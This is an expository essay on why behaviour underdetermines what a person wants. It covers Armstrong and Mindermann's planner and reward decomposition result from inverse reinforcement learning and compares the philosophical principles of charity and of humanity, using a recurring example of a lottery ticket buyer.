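# The principle of humanity and the principle of charity: what an interpreter should assume about other minds

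## Why behaviour alone does not show what a person wants

A person's behaviour, however much of it one sees, fits many different accounts of what that person wants. Anyone who interprets other people, by attributing beliefs and desires to them based on what they do and say, therefore has to presume something about their minds. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity presumes that the other person is mostly right, or mostly rational. One who follows the principle of humanity, which the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed, presumes that the other person believes and desires much as the interpreter would in the same position. Economists who use purchases to estimate what consumers want also need a presumption of this kind, as do engineers who build machines to learn human preferences from examples.

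Take Ana. Each Friday she can buy a lottery ticket or save the money, and she always buys. Here are four readings of her.

| Reading | What Ana wants | How she gets from wants to action | What would help her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The thrill of the draw | She chooses well | Leave her to it, or give her a ticket |
| B | Money | She overrates small chances | Explain the odds |
| C | Money | She always picks what defeats her wants | Take the choice out of her hands |
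| D | Nothing | She buys by reflex | Nothing, since no outcome is better for her than another |

The odds of winning a jackpot are about 1 in 300 million, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why do people play the lottery*. If a ticket costs $2 and the jackpot is $100 million, the ticket is worth about 33 cents on average, ignoring tax and smaller prizes. Under Reading B, if Ana treats the chance as ten times what it is, the ticket seems worth $3.33 to her, and a person who wants only money will buy it.

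All four readings give the same forecast for every Friday. That forecast is enough for deciding how many tickets to print, but not for helping Ana, because a free ticket is a kindness under reading A and an encouragement to waste money under reading B. The AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong makes this contrast in the essay *Preferences as an instinctive stance*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described an "intentional stance", in which an observer treats something as a rational agent to predict it better. Armstrong adds that people also infer preferences in order to satisfy them.

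### Splitting a person into planner and reward function

The most exact statement of the difficulty comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their setting is inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what a subject wants by watching what the subject does. They describe a subject with three objects:

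- A policy, π, gives the subject's action in every situation. Ana's policy has "buy" as its entry for Friday.
- A reward function, R, states what the subject wants. It gives each action in each situation a number, here between −1 and 1.
- A planner, p, turns wants into actions. It takes in a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the subject's rationality along with every bias and limit.

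A planner p and a reward function R form a decomposition of an observed policy π if together they produce it, so that p(R) = π. The interpreter sees π and wants to find R, but does not know p either.

Readings A, C and D of Ana correspond to decompositions that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. In reading A, the reward function gives 1 to whatever Ana does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. Reading C reverses the sign of both, so her actual choice scores −1 and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. In reading D, the reward function is zero everywhere and the planner returns Ana's policy whatever reward function it receives. Reading B represents what they call a "reasonable" decomposition, one that agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational.

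Reading A is a sensible account of one habit, since plenty of people do enjoy the draw. It becomes degenerate when an interpreter explains everything Ana does in the same way. The interpreter would then have to say that she wanted to miss her train and to misspell her own address, and could never count anything she did as a mistake.

### What the theorem establishes

The first result is that any reward function fits any behaviour. Suppose someone claims that Ana wants above all to be bitten by dogs. Combining that reward function with reading D's planner, which ignores its input and returns her actual policy, reproduces all her purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. It works because nothing so far limits what a planner may be.

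In practice, this means that an assistant that does not know Ana's reward function cannot choose a policy that is sure to be tolerable whatever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how much worse a policy does by some reward function than the best policy would have done. For any policy the assistant adopts, there is some reward function by which the policy's regret is at least half of the worst possible.

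Reversing both the planner and the reward function also leaves behaviour unchanged. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives exactly what p applied to R gives, because the two minus signs cancel. In the reversed version of reading B, the sensible one, Ana wants to be rid of her money, overrates small chances just as before, and picks whichever option looks worst by her own wants, so she still buys the ticket. Her purchases therefore cannot show whether she wants money and is bad at getting it or wants to lose money and is bad at losing it.

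When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of the object. Suppose we have the shortest program that prints the simplest decomposition of Ana's policy. One more short instruction applies the planner to the reward function to produce her policy, and another wraps the policy up as reading A, C or D. So each of these three degenerate readings is at most a few instructions longer than the simplest decomposition. Reversal adds just as little, since it needs only two minus signs.

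Program length depends on the programming language, and one could rig a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible reading. The result therefore holds for "reasonable" languages, those that can express the wrapping and reversing steps briefly. Counting running time as well as length does not help, because reading D still scores as simple, and so do A and C if the planner may inspect the program that computes the reward function. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every technique by which machine learning favours simple models. He does take it as suggestive evidence that those techniques would fail too.

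### Why more observation does not help

Explaining the odds to Ana and seeing whether she stops buying tickets would not settle which reading is right. The theorem applies even when the interpreter knows her full policy, including what she does after a lesson in probability and what she answers when someone asks her what she wants. If the lesson stops her, that seems to support reading B, but the other readings can also account for it. On a decomposition in the style of A, she likes tickets until someone explains the odds and likes saving afterwards. On one in the style of D, the lesson switches off a reflex. An ordinary person finds both of these accounts absurd, which leaves the question of where that person got the standard for judging them.

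This is what separates the result from milder forms of the problem that economists and engineers already knew. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the two disciplines' methods for inferring preferences from sequences of choices. Both assume that the chooser maximises expected reward, and even so, more than one reward function can account for the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact extent of the ambiguity for one standard model of the chooser. Fix how the world responds to actions and how heavily the subject discounts the future. Then one can add to the reward any term of the form

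Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

without changing a single choice. Here Φ is a function that gives a number to each situation s, β is the discount factor, and E[Φ(s′)] is the average value of Φ in the situation that comes next. Over time these terms cancel, apart from the one for the starting point, which no choice can alter.

If the subject is rational, an interpreter can narrow down what they want by watching them in many different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann note that with enough variety, the only remaining uncertainty is about scale, such as whether every number is doubled, which does not affect which options the subject prefers. The ambiguity they themselves identify remains however varied the environments are, because a suitable planner can account for the subject's behaviour in any new environment.

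Behaviour also underdetermines beliefs, even when the subject makes no mistakes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments turn out for its patients. Two different internal models of the body fit all of that experience, but they differ on which treatment is better for new patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The second treatment has the higher expected payoff under one model (0.8 against 0.2), and the first has the higher expected payoff under the other (0.8 against 0.4). An observer who knows the system's whole record, and knows that it always does what it believes best, still cannot tell which treatment it will choose for these patients.

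### The part that is argued and not proved

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate readings are close to the simplest possible, and that a sensible reading has a reversed version that is about as complex. They also conjecture, with informal support, that sensible readings are much more complex than degenerate ones, so a search for the simplest explanation would pass over the sensible ones.

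They first point to how detailed human error is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods. A real decomposition would have to include the size of that effect for each person and each product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point to how much judgements of rationality vary. In a study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Lastly, thinkers have long looked for a simple rule that leads from behaviour to wants without finding one.

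These considerations make it likely that a sensible decomposition is complicated, but they do not show that it is more complicated than the alternatives. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that generates it might well compute it from something like real wants and real biases. If so, the degenerate readings, which have to contain the whole policy, would be slightly longer than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann's best reply is that a sensible decomposition contains information that the bare policy lacks about how far the subject falls short of her own wants in each situation. Under readings A and D the shortfall is zero everywhere, and under C it never varies, so stating it takes almost no information. The reply works only if no short program can compute the shortfall from the behaviour, which nobody has proved.

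Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible reading would be only a handful of symbols shorter than its degenerate rivals, and at most a couple of minus signs shorter than its own reversal. Differences that small are a weak basis for deciding whether to help Ana get richer or poorer.

### Looking inside

The theorem takes into account everything the subject would do, but not how the subject works inside. Armstrong and Mindermann give a case where the inner workings seem to settle what the subject wants. Alice is playing poker and holds a full house that only one improbable hand could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weak. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that his hand is strong. The two reward functions are exact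 opposites in this hand, but both lead her to stay in. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she stays in when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

This works only if the parts of the program called "cards" and "chance of winning" are what their names suggest, and a brain has no such labels. Armstrong's later essay *Learning human preferences* points out that someone who has an agent's full algorithm but no labels can swap the tags "beliefs" and "preferences" and keep the same diagram. They can also redraw the boundaries so that the part that selects actions takes up nearly the whole agent and the preferences shrink to a conduit, which is reading D again. The essay proposes adding assumptions from outside, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs,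 or that a red face and shouting mean anger.

### How people manage it

People routinely judge that a friend wants to lose weight but lacks willpower, or that a colleague means well but plans badly, and others often agree. Yet the theorem applies to human interpreters as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some prior assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. Such assumptions specify what counts as wanting something or as a mistake, which behaviour alone cannot establish. They are part of the interpretive prior, which is everything an interpreter assumes about a subject's mind before looking at the subject's behaviour. An assumption that favours one decomposition over others that fit the behaviour equally well acts as a symmetry-breaker.

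Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, found that lottery ticket sales respond more to the expected value of the jackpot than to the price, and do not respond to changes in the second prize. That pattern is consistent with people giving small probabilities too much weight, as Ana does under reading B. In the working-paper version, they also report that lottery spending is strongly associated with innumeracy and poor statistical reasoning. Most readers will reasonably take this as good evidence for B over A, but it counts as evidence because they already attribute innumeracy to the planner, as a defect in how people choose. That assumption breaks the symmetry between the readings, since someone who insisted that innumerate people simply have a stronger taste for tickets could fit the same figures.

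The inference to shared assumptions seems right, since behaviour alone cannot explain why people agree about what someone wants. It is less clear how much people share, though Armstrong and Mindermann's examples of disagreement, between cultures and over the Allais paradox, suggest that the overlap is partial. The theorem also does not identify the assumptions. Philosophy offers two candidates, both older than the theorem: the principle of charity, the presumption that the subject is mostly right or rational, and the principle of humanity, the presumption that the subject is like the interpreter.

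## The principle of charity

Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959, while working on the narrower question of what makes a name refer to one thing and not another. In his example, as Siantonas (2023) presents it in *Knowledge and Content*, a man called Charles makes five statements about someone he calls "Caesar": that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar), and married Boudica. We understand everything in these statements except the name, and we know no Roman history, so we search through every individual there has ever been. Nobody fits all five descriptions. One man fits the first four, and a different man married Boudica. Wilson's rule is to choose whoever makes the most of Charles's statements true. "Caesar" therefore refers to Julius Caesar, and Charles is wrong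 about the marriage.

The rule depends only on how many of Charles's statements are true, not on how he acquired them. He might have memorised eight sentences about Caesar as a boy, half of them false, and by luck forgotten most of the false ones. Wilson offers no direct argument for the rule, but Siantonas suggests one on his behalf. When Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, he is in effect stipulating that "Caesar" stands for whoever conquered Gaul, and the name then belongs to whoever meets most of his stipulations.

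That argument works only because we already understand "conquered Gaul". A year after Wilson, W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who has no such help. She arrives among people whose language nobody has translated, and can observe only which sentences they accept or reject, and when. Gibson (2010) describes how Quine's linguist begins in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*. If adding a word to a short sentence makes people reject what they accepted and accept what they rejected, she translates the word as "not". If people accept two sentences joined by a word exactly when they accept each separately, she translates that word as "and". She can therefore never report that anyone accepts "p and not p", because that person would have to both accept and reject p.

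Quine's reason for translating this way was that "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". Siantonas compares this to Hume's argument about miracles, in which one weighs two unlikely things and believes the less unlikely. Quine later put the rule as "save the obvious", and called a sentence obvious if nearly everyone in a community accepts it without hesitation. If people standing in the rain reject a sentence, the linguist has reason not to translate it as "It is raining".

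Donald Davidson applied charity to everything a person believes. Suppose Kurt accepts the sentence "Es regnet", partly because of what it means in his language and partly because of what he believes about the weather. An interpreter sees only that he accepts it. To work out what the sentence means, Davidson presumes that Kurt is mostly right. If Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining and at no other time, the interpreter can conclude that the sentence is true in his language when it is raining.

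In a 1973 paper, Davidson first described the aim as maximizing agreement between interpreter and speaker, and then as optimizing it. Jackman's *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* (2003) gives a case that shows why the change matters. Suppose Kurt also says "Es regnet" whenever an air conditioner drips on his head. An interpreter who simply counted truths would conclude that the sentence covers drips as well as rain. Davidson allows for "intelligible error", and a drip feels enough like rain that Kurt's mistake is easy to understand. Gibson adds that an interpreter could never literally count truths, since there are infinitely many sentences to consider. Richard Grandy objected, also in 1973, that maximizing truth can lead an interpreter to credit speakers with beliefs about things they have never come across.

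### Where the versions differ

| Version | Truth or rationality | Maximum or threshold | Working rule or condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson | Truth | Maximum | Condition on what a name refers to |
| Quine | Truth, above all in logic and obvious matters | Neither: it bars obvious falsehoods one at a time | Disputed |
| Davidson | Both | Both | Condition of having beliefs at all |

Truth and rationality are different, since a careful person can be wrong and a careless one can guess right. Jackman complains that Davidson conflates them although they do different jobs. With Wilson's kind of charity, an interpreter starts from sentences that a speaker is already known to accept and finds meanings for them. An interpreter who assumes the speaker is rational can also use that assumption to help work out which sentences the speaker accepts. For instance, the interpreter can assume that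 someone who believes one thing would not believe another that conflicts with it.

A maximum and a threshold can also rule out different interpretations. If one interpretation makes 90 per cent of Kurt's beliefs true and another makes 95 per cent true, both pass a threshold of "mostly true", but only the second is the maximum. If the best available interpretation makes only 30 per cent true, it is the maximum but fails the threshold. Gibson points out that Davidson defends the threshold and then wrongly treats that defence as support for the maximum.

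The third difference has the largest consequences. An interpreter who treats charity as a working rule can drop it when the evidence goes against it. Davidson thought that if we cannot interpret a creature as having largely true and consistent beliefs, we have no reason to say it has any. On that view no experiment could discover a mostly irrational thinker, because nothing would count as one. Gibson argues against this by describing a component of the mind, modelled on Freud's id, that has wishes but does not follow rational norms. The component need only be scientifically possible, since Davidson's claim is about what any mind must be like. Gibson leans towards reading Quine's charity as a condition, at least for logic, while Jackman takes the 1960 version to be a common-sense guide for translators.

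### Error against a background of truth

Davidson's main argument for the threshold is that we can identify an error only in someone who is right about a good deal else. Siantonas illustrates this with a person who says, "There is milk in the fridge," when there is none. To say that this person has a false belief about the fridge, we have to be sure that the belief is about the fridge. Our confidence seems to come from the person's many other beliefs, such as that there is a fridge in the house, that fridges are cold, and that milk keeps better when it is cold. If the person lacked these beliefs, and thought that the thing in question was warm, had no door and grew in the garden, we would lose our reason for thinking that they were talking about a fridge, and therefore our reason for thinking that they were wrong about one.

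Davidson concluded from this that it is doubtful whether anyone ever really believed that the earth is flat. Siantonas replies that Aristotle argued against people who did believe it, naming Anaximenes, Anaxagoras and Democritus. Davidson's argument also does not require this conclusion. Someone who thinks the earth is flat can still know that it is underfoot, that crops grow in it and that the sky is above it. These beliefs are enough to make the mistake one about the earth.

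Colin McGinn raised a more basic objection. He argued that we can often tell what a belief is about by watching how a person interacts with things. If someone walks to the fridge, opens it and looks inside, they are looking at it and handling it whatever they believe. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because we can see which object a person is dealing with but not whether they take it to be a fridge, a cupboard or a shrine. To work that out, we need to know some of their other beliefs.

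Names are a harder case for charity. Saul Kripke argued that we could still refer to the logician Gödel by his name even if everything we believed about him were false of him and true of someone else. Jackman defends charity by giving more weight to firmly held commitments. One commitment is firmer than another if the speaker would keep it and give up the other on learning that one of them was false. A speaker who would sooner give up "Gödel proved the theorem" than "Gödel is the man my teachers were talking about" might then still be referring to Gödel. But this defense requires the speaker to have a true belief about how they got the name, and it is not obvious that everyone who uses a name has one.

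The argument therefore supports the modest claim that to be wrong about a subject, a person has to be right about enough to have that subject in mind. It does not show that most of anyone's beliefs are true, let alone that an interpreter should treat as many as possible as true. It also allows for Ana's supposed mistake, since she could know that there is a draw, that tickets cost money and that winners are paid, and still greatly overrate her chance of winning.

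### How strict charity should be

Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, a paper by a philosopher and a psychologist, asked how strictly anyone who studies people should avoid calling them irrational. By "rational" they meant conforming to the best standards currently available. They distinguished five degrees of strictness:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
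2. Do not favour in advance the interpretation on which they are irrational.
3. Call them irrational only if you have an empirically justified account of what they are doing when they depart from the standard.
4. Call them irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
5. Never call them irrational.

Each of the five levels can apply to translating what people say, describing how they draw inferences, or explaining what they choose, which makes fifteen principles. Thagard and Nisbett find levels 1 and 2 too weak to be helpful, reject levels 4 and 5, and adopt level 3.

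One of their cases about translation is Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. He was deliberately challenging the law of non-contradiction, so a translator who removed the contradiction would get him wrong. They also cite Ernest Gellner's account of a religious status among Moroccan Berbers. People believe that God selects those who hold it, but in fact the surrounding tribesmen do. This is weaker evidence, because it may show only that many people share a false belief, not that anyone accepts a contradiction.

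The evidence on inference is harder to explain away. In one experiment, people judged that a day with an unusual proportion of boys was no more likely at a hospital with 15 births a day than at one with 45. The proportion typically differs from half by about 13 percentage points at the smaller hospital and about 7 at the larger. In another experiment, people read about a squalid case of someone living on welfare, and thought worse of welfare recipients afterwards. Their opinion fell just as far when the experimenters told them that the case was highly untypical. Thagard and Nisbett add that students reason better about such problems after training in statistics. An interpreter at level 5 would have to say that the students were already reasoning correctly before the training, which leaves their improvement unexplained.

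Thagard and Nisbett concede that charity is easiest to defend when explaining choices. So many beliefs and desires may lie behind an action that one can nearly always find some that would justify it. When people bet badly in experiments, for example, defenders of their rationality reply that they were playing for amusement or self-esteem, not money. Thagard and Nisbett accept that this may be true, but want independent evidence for it. Otherwise researchers can never discover that people choose badly, and nobody can help them choose better. Strict charity can also make us less kind, because if other people never reason badly, we have to conclude that those who harm us meant to.

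This is a good argument against level 5, and against level 4 wherever errors are common. It weakens Davidson's position less than Thagard and Nisbett suppose, because the people who misjudged the hospitals knew what hospitals, births and boys are, and so had the background of true belief that his threshold requires. Thagard and Nisbett have a stronger case against his claim that people are generally right about what causes their own emotions and actions, since in experiments people named influences that had made no difference and denied ones that had.

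### Rationality as an idealization

An interpreter can start by assuming that people are rational while knowing that they often are not, much as a physicist who knows about friction begins with a frictionless surface. Thagard and Nisbett report that Elliott Sober defended the assumption in roughly this way. He compared a model in which people have a sound reasoning mechanism that adverse conditions sometimes disturb with one in which the mechanism itself is faulty, and he preferred the first as simpler, since most of the inferences people make are valid. Linguists similarly credit native speakers with knowing their grammar despite occasional slips. Dennett supported the idealization for another reason, because we have to suppose that people draw the consequences of their beliefs in order to predict what they will do from those beliefs.

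Thagard and Nisbett answer that Sober's model is simpler only while errors are rare. Once people regularly make the same error on the same kind of problem, the theorist has to invent a disturbance for each kind, and a model with a faulty mechanism is simpler. They also reject the comparison with grammar, because skill in statistical reasoning varies widely even among educated adults. They do allow that rationality may be a useful first approximation.

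That concession gives the defender most of what he needs for prediction. The difficulty is greater for an interpreter who wants to know what someone wants. A physicist can measure friction by comparing how a block moves with how it would have moved without friction. To measure Ana's irrationality the same way, we would have to compare her choices with the ones that would best serve her wants, but those wants are what we are trying to find out. Allowing for random slips, as in the "Boltzmann-rational" models common in machine learning, does not help much with a person who buys a ticket every Friday.

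### Ana under strict and moderate charity

An interpreter who applies level 5 to Ana's inferences and choices can immediately rule out reading C, on which she wants money but always picks what defeats her wants. Excluding C requires an assumption of rationality. Counting true beliefs would not be enough, because a person who reliably picks the worst option may know all the facts about tickets and odds. Reading D, on which Ana buys by reflex, remains possible because buying by reflex would not make her irrational. To exclude D, the interpreter must separately presume that she wants something.

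Reading B, on which she wants money and overrates small chances, is ruled out along with C. If she believes that her chance is ten times what it is, buying a ticket is sensible given that belief, but she has made a bad inference. If she knows the odds and gives them too much weight when she decides, the fault is in the choice. Either way, a strict interpreter has to explain her purchases differently, most obviously by saying that she enjoys the draw. This treats her mistake as a taste, which leaves no point in explaining the odds to her. An interpreter who treated all her behaviour this way would arrive at the degenerate form of reading A. Level 4 is hardly better here, because reading A fits her purchases exactly as well as B does, so they could never amount to overwhelming evidence for B.

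At level 3 the interpreter may adopt B, because there is an account of what Ana would be doing. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people multiply the value of an outcome by a "decision weight" that breaks the rules of probability, rather than by its probability. No comparable account explains how someone would come to choose the option she considers worst every time, so the interpreter may not adopt C unless somebody supplies one. The interpreter may still adopt A, since level 3 limits only when we may call people irrational. Moderate charity thus favors B over C but does not decide between A and B.

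Whether an account of an error is believable also depends on the interpreter. Thagard and Nisbett quote the philosopher Stephen Stich, who held that we can comfortably describe people's errors in terms of beliefs and desires only when we can imagine making those errors ourselves. Most of us can imagine being too hopeful about a lottery ticket, but few can imagine wanting money and always choosing whatever loses it.

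## Grandy's principle of humanity

In Stich's remark, the interpreter is the standard for which errors are believable. Richard Grandy based a principle of interpretation on that kind of comparison in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). Unlike charity, his principle of humanity can favour a reading on which the subject is wrong, if the interpreter would have made the same mistake.

### From translation to prediction

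Grandy starts from what translation is for. As Siantonas reconstructs it, the argument has four steps:

1. We translate what people say in order to predict what they will do. Their words tell us what they believe and desire, and from that we work out how they will act.
2. To get from beliefs and desires to actions, we need a model of how the two work together in a person.
3. The model we have is ourselves. We know how our own beliefs and desires hang together, so we consider what we would think, say and do in the subject's position.
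4. If a translation connects the subject's beliefs and desires in a way "too bizarre for us to make sense of", our model gives no prediction. The translation is then useless, and we should look for another.

Siantonas illustrates the last step with a bridegroom. Suppose we translate his words so that he wants to dance with his bride and believes he will look clumsy if he does. We can predict that he will dance, because we know how most of us would weigh a little embarrassment against dancing at our own wedding. Now suppose our translation has him wanting to dance with an abacus and believing that this will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. We cannot tell whether he sees that as a reason for or against dancing.

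Grandy's condition is therefore about how attitudes connect. In the wording Gibson quotes, the "pattern of relations among beliefs, desires, and the world" that we attribute to someone should be as similar as possible to our own.

The third step is the least secure. Grandy considered another model, decision theory, which predicts that a person will choose the option with the best average outcome, given how likely she thinks each outcome is and how much she wants it. He allowed that it might work if we knew everything the person believed and desired, but said we don't predict people this way in practice. Gibson remarks that Grandy gives little argument for setting it aside. How people predict each other in practice is also an empirical question, and psychologists have since disagreed about it.

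Even if all four steps hold, they support the principle of humanity only as an aid to prediction. All four readings of Ana predict what she does on Fridays equally well. Grandy's argument helps an interpreter who has seen only some of Ana's behavior and must guess the rest, such as whether she would keep buying tickets after a large win. But it does not show that the reading that makes guessing easiest is the one that gets her wants right.

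A subject might also really be bizarre. Siantonas reports that Colin McGinn considered a being that systematically distrusts its own experience, and said that such a being is possible but impossible to interpret. The same could be true of the man with the abacus. Grandy called humanity a "pragmatic constraint" on translation, which leaves room for a subject who has beliefs and desires even though we cannot understand him.

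### The man with a martini

Grandy's case against charity uses an example set at a party. Paul arrives, looks at a man drinking a martini, and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." That man is not a philosopher, but there is a philosopher drinking a martini in the garden, out of Paul's sight.

An interpreter who wants to make as much of what Paul says true as possible should take him to mean the man in the garden. The remark is true of that man and false of the man in front of Paul. But nobody at the party would understand Paul that way, because he has mistaken the man in front of him for a philosopher and doesn't know the man in the garden exists.

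The principle of humanity gives the natural answer, that Paul is mistaken about the man nearby. In Paul's place, we would have no opinion about a man we had never seen or heard of, but we might easily be wrong about someone standing in front of us. In Gibson's retelling, Paul makes the mistake because someone calls the nearby man "Ron" and describes him as a philatelist, and Paul mishears this as "John" and "philosopher". Each of these steps is ordinary, whereas nothing could explain how Paul came to hold a belief about the man in the garden. Grandy concludes that we should prefer "an explicable falsehood" to "a mysterious truth".

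He then gives a more general reason why Paul cannot mean the man in the garden. We hold what Grandy calls a causal theory of belief, according to which people form beliefs about a thing only if it has affected them, however indirectly. Paul could have beliefs about the philosopher if he had seen him, read one of his books or heard a friend mention him, but nothing like this has happened. Siantonas explains that Grandy extends this causal requirement to knowledge, because knowing something about a thing requires having a belief about it, and to reference, because what a speaker's words refer to depends on which beliefs we can attribute to him.

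This restriction applies to beliefs about a particular thing. If Paul had said, "At least one person here with a martini is a philosopher," the man in the garden would have made his remark true, even though Paul had never come across him. That remark is about the party in general, and Paul could believe it because he knows what his host's friends are like. In Grandy's case, Paul has one man in mind, and the causal link determines which man that is.

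Grandy saw some value in agreement between interpreter and subject. He thought Quine was right to protect obvious truths but wrong to treat a sentence as simply obvious or not. Obviousness comes in degrees, and it depends on the speaker's situation, including his attention, expectations, instruments and past experience. The person who poured the drinks cannot easily be wrong about whether a glass holds gin or water, but someone across the room can. An interpreter should therefore insist more on agreement with the person who poured.

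### What has to be similar

"Interpret others as like yourself" is too vague to serve as a rule, because it leaves open whether the likeness is in people's attitudes, in how those attitudes relate to each other and the world, or in the mental processes that produce them.

If the likeness is in the attitudes, the interpreter presumes that the subject believes and wants what she does. Paul's case shows that this is a bad rule. Suppose she knows that the man in front of Paul is a plumber. If Paul shares her beliefs, he doesn't think that this man is a philosopher, so he must be talking about somebody else. She therefore wrongly picks the man in the garden again. An interpreter can count as true only what she believes, so maximising shared beliefs has the same result as maximising truth. The rule also works badly for desires, since it leads people to buy their friends the presents they would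 like themselves.

Grandy's own formula allows the interpreter and Paul to disagree about the man as long as their beliefs depend on their circumstances in similar ways. She thinks he is a plumber because he once mended her boiler, and Paul thinks he is a philosopher because he misheard an introduction. If she had misheard the introduction and never had trouble with her boiler, she would also think he was a philosopher.

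Similar processes are also required, because minds that work differently can still produce the same answers. A child and a pocket calculator both give 56 for seven times eight, but only the child is likely to say 54 when tired. Two people whose minds work the same way can also connect their beliefs differently because one has had more training. For example, many people asked about the two hospitals wrongly say that a day with an unusual proportion of boys is no more likely at the smaller one. An interpreter who knows statistics would not draw that conclusion, so if she expects the subject's beliefs to be related as hers are now, she has reason to suspect that she has misunderstood his words. If she presumes only that his mind works as hers does, she can imagine never having studied statistics and see that she might well have given the same answer.

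Gibson complains that Grandy never lists the relations that matter. It is unclear whether they are all relations that ought to hold, as when a belief rests on good evidence, or whether they include bad habits of thought that most people share. Edward Stein reads the principle as allowing for the bad habits, and Gibson provisionally follows him. On that reading, the interpreter should assume that others reason the way people, including herself, actually do.

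It is also unclear what counts as the subject's "position". If it covers only his physical surroundings, anyone with a different upbringing will seem strange. If it also covers his beliefs and desires, the interpreter must already know what she is trying to find out before she can imagine being in his position. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock made this objection. Gibson replies that the interpreter need not know the subject's beliefs and desires first. She can compare several complete interpretations, each with its own set of beliefs and desires, and see in which one the connections among his beliefs, desires and surroundings are most like the connections among her own.

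This reply works for relations, but Gibson points to a second circle that it does not remove. To judge whether the subject's pattern resembles her own, the interpreter has to know what she herself believes and wants, so she has already interpreted one person. That need not worry someone who only wants to understand Paul, but it would have worried Davidson, who was trying to explain what it is to have beliefs and desires and could not assume that an interpreter already knew her own.

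### Four cases compared

Paul was mistaken about a fact. Marek's case shows how the principles handle wants. He swims in a freezing lake every morning in January and says the cold is the best part of his day, but the interpreter hates the cold. The table compares his case with Paul's, Ana's and that of someone who gives the usual wrong answer about the hospitals. It splits charity into two rules, maximising truth and never calling anyone irrational. It uses humanity in Grandy's sense, which assumes that other people's beliefs and desires are related to each other and to the world much as ours are, including through common bad habits of thought.

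| Case | Charity: most truths | Charity: never irrational | Humanity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paul and the martini | He means the man in the garden and is right | He means the man in front of him, the only one he has evidence about | He means the man in front of him and is wrong, as we might be |
| Ana's tickets | Her purchases alone decide nothing | She enjoys the draw | She enjoys the draw, or she wants money and overrates her chances |
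| The hospitals | If his words could mean something true, they do | He must have understood a different question | He has made a common mistake |
| Marek's swimming | He is right that he enjoys it | He has some want that swimming serves | He enjoys the cold as the interpreter enjoys other things |

How the interpreter understands Marek depends largely on where she looks for similarity between them. If she expects him to share her tastes, she will decide that he swims for his health or to impress people, and that he is not being frank about it. If she looks at how his attitudes relate to his actions, she will notice that he gets up early to swim, talks about it beforehand and sulks when the lake is closed, as she does for things she enjoys. If he said he loved swimming but avoided the lake and cheered up whenever he missed a morning, she would have reason to doubt him.

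Ana's case shows an advantage of humanity over charity. Strict charity excludes reading C, on which she always defeats her own wants, but not reading D, on which she buys by reflex and wants nothing. Humanity excludes both. A person who prefers no outcome to any other is unlike anyone the interpreter knows, including herself, even though people do buy some things out of habit. Humanity also keeps the interpreter from extending reading A to everything Ana does. People do enjoy lotteries, but nobody enjoys or intends everything she does, so an interpreter who models Ana on herself will expect her to make mistakes. Humanity is therefore a symmetry-breaker against all the degenerate decompositions Armstrong and Mindermann describe, though it is itself a normative assumption.

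An interpreter cannot use the principle of humanity to choose between saying that Ana enjoys the draw and saying that she overrates the odds, since both explanations are familiar. The first will seem more natural to an interpreter who buys tickets for fun, and the second to one who used to plan how to spend the jackpot. If each follows her own case, they will describe Ana differently on the same evidence. Critics have therefore objected that the principle makes a person's wants depend on who is interpreting them.

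### Normative and projective principles

Daniel Dennett put the contrast in general terms in a short article at the end of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987). *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?* reports that he saw philosophers converging on the view that, strictly speaking, beliefs and desires do not exist, but that we cannot in practice do without talking about them. They still had to explain how we decide which ones to attribute. Jago (2006), in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, reports Dennett's two answers. Under a normative principle, we attribute the attitudes that a person ought to have in her circumstances. Under a projective principle, we attribute those that we would have ourselves. Jago counts Davidson's charity and Dennett's own intentional stance as normative, while Grandy's principle is projective.

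Jago's criticism of the normative group helps explain the appeal of projection. Dennett's method is to work out what the subject ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Suppose a chess player could win by a particular series of moves but has too little time to find it. The method predicts that he will win, because he knows the rules and can see the board, which is all the information he needs. It also predicts that a student who wants to pass a logic exam will get nearly everything right, since the answers follow from things she already believes.

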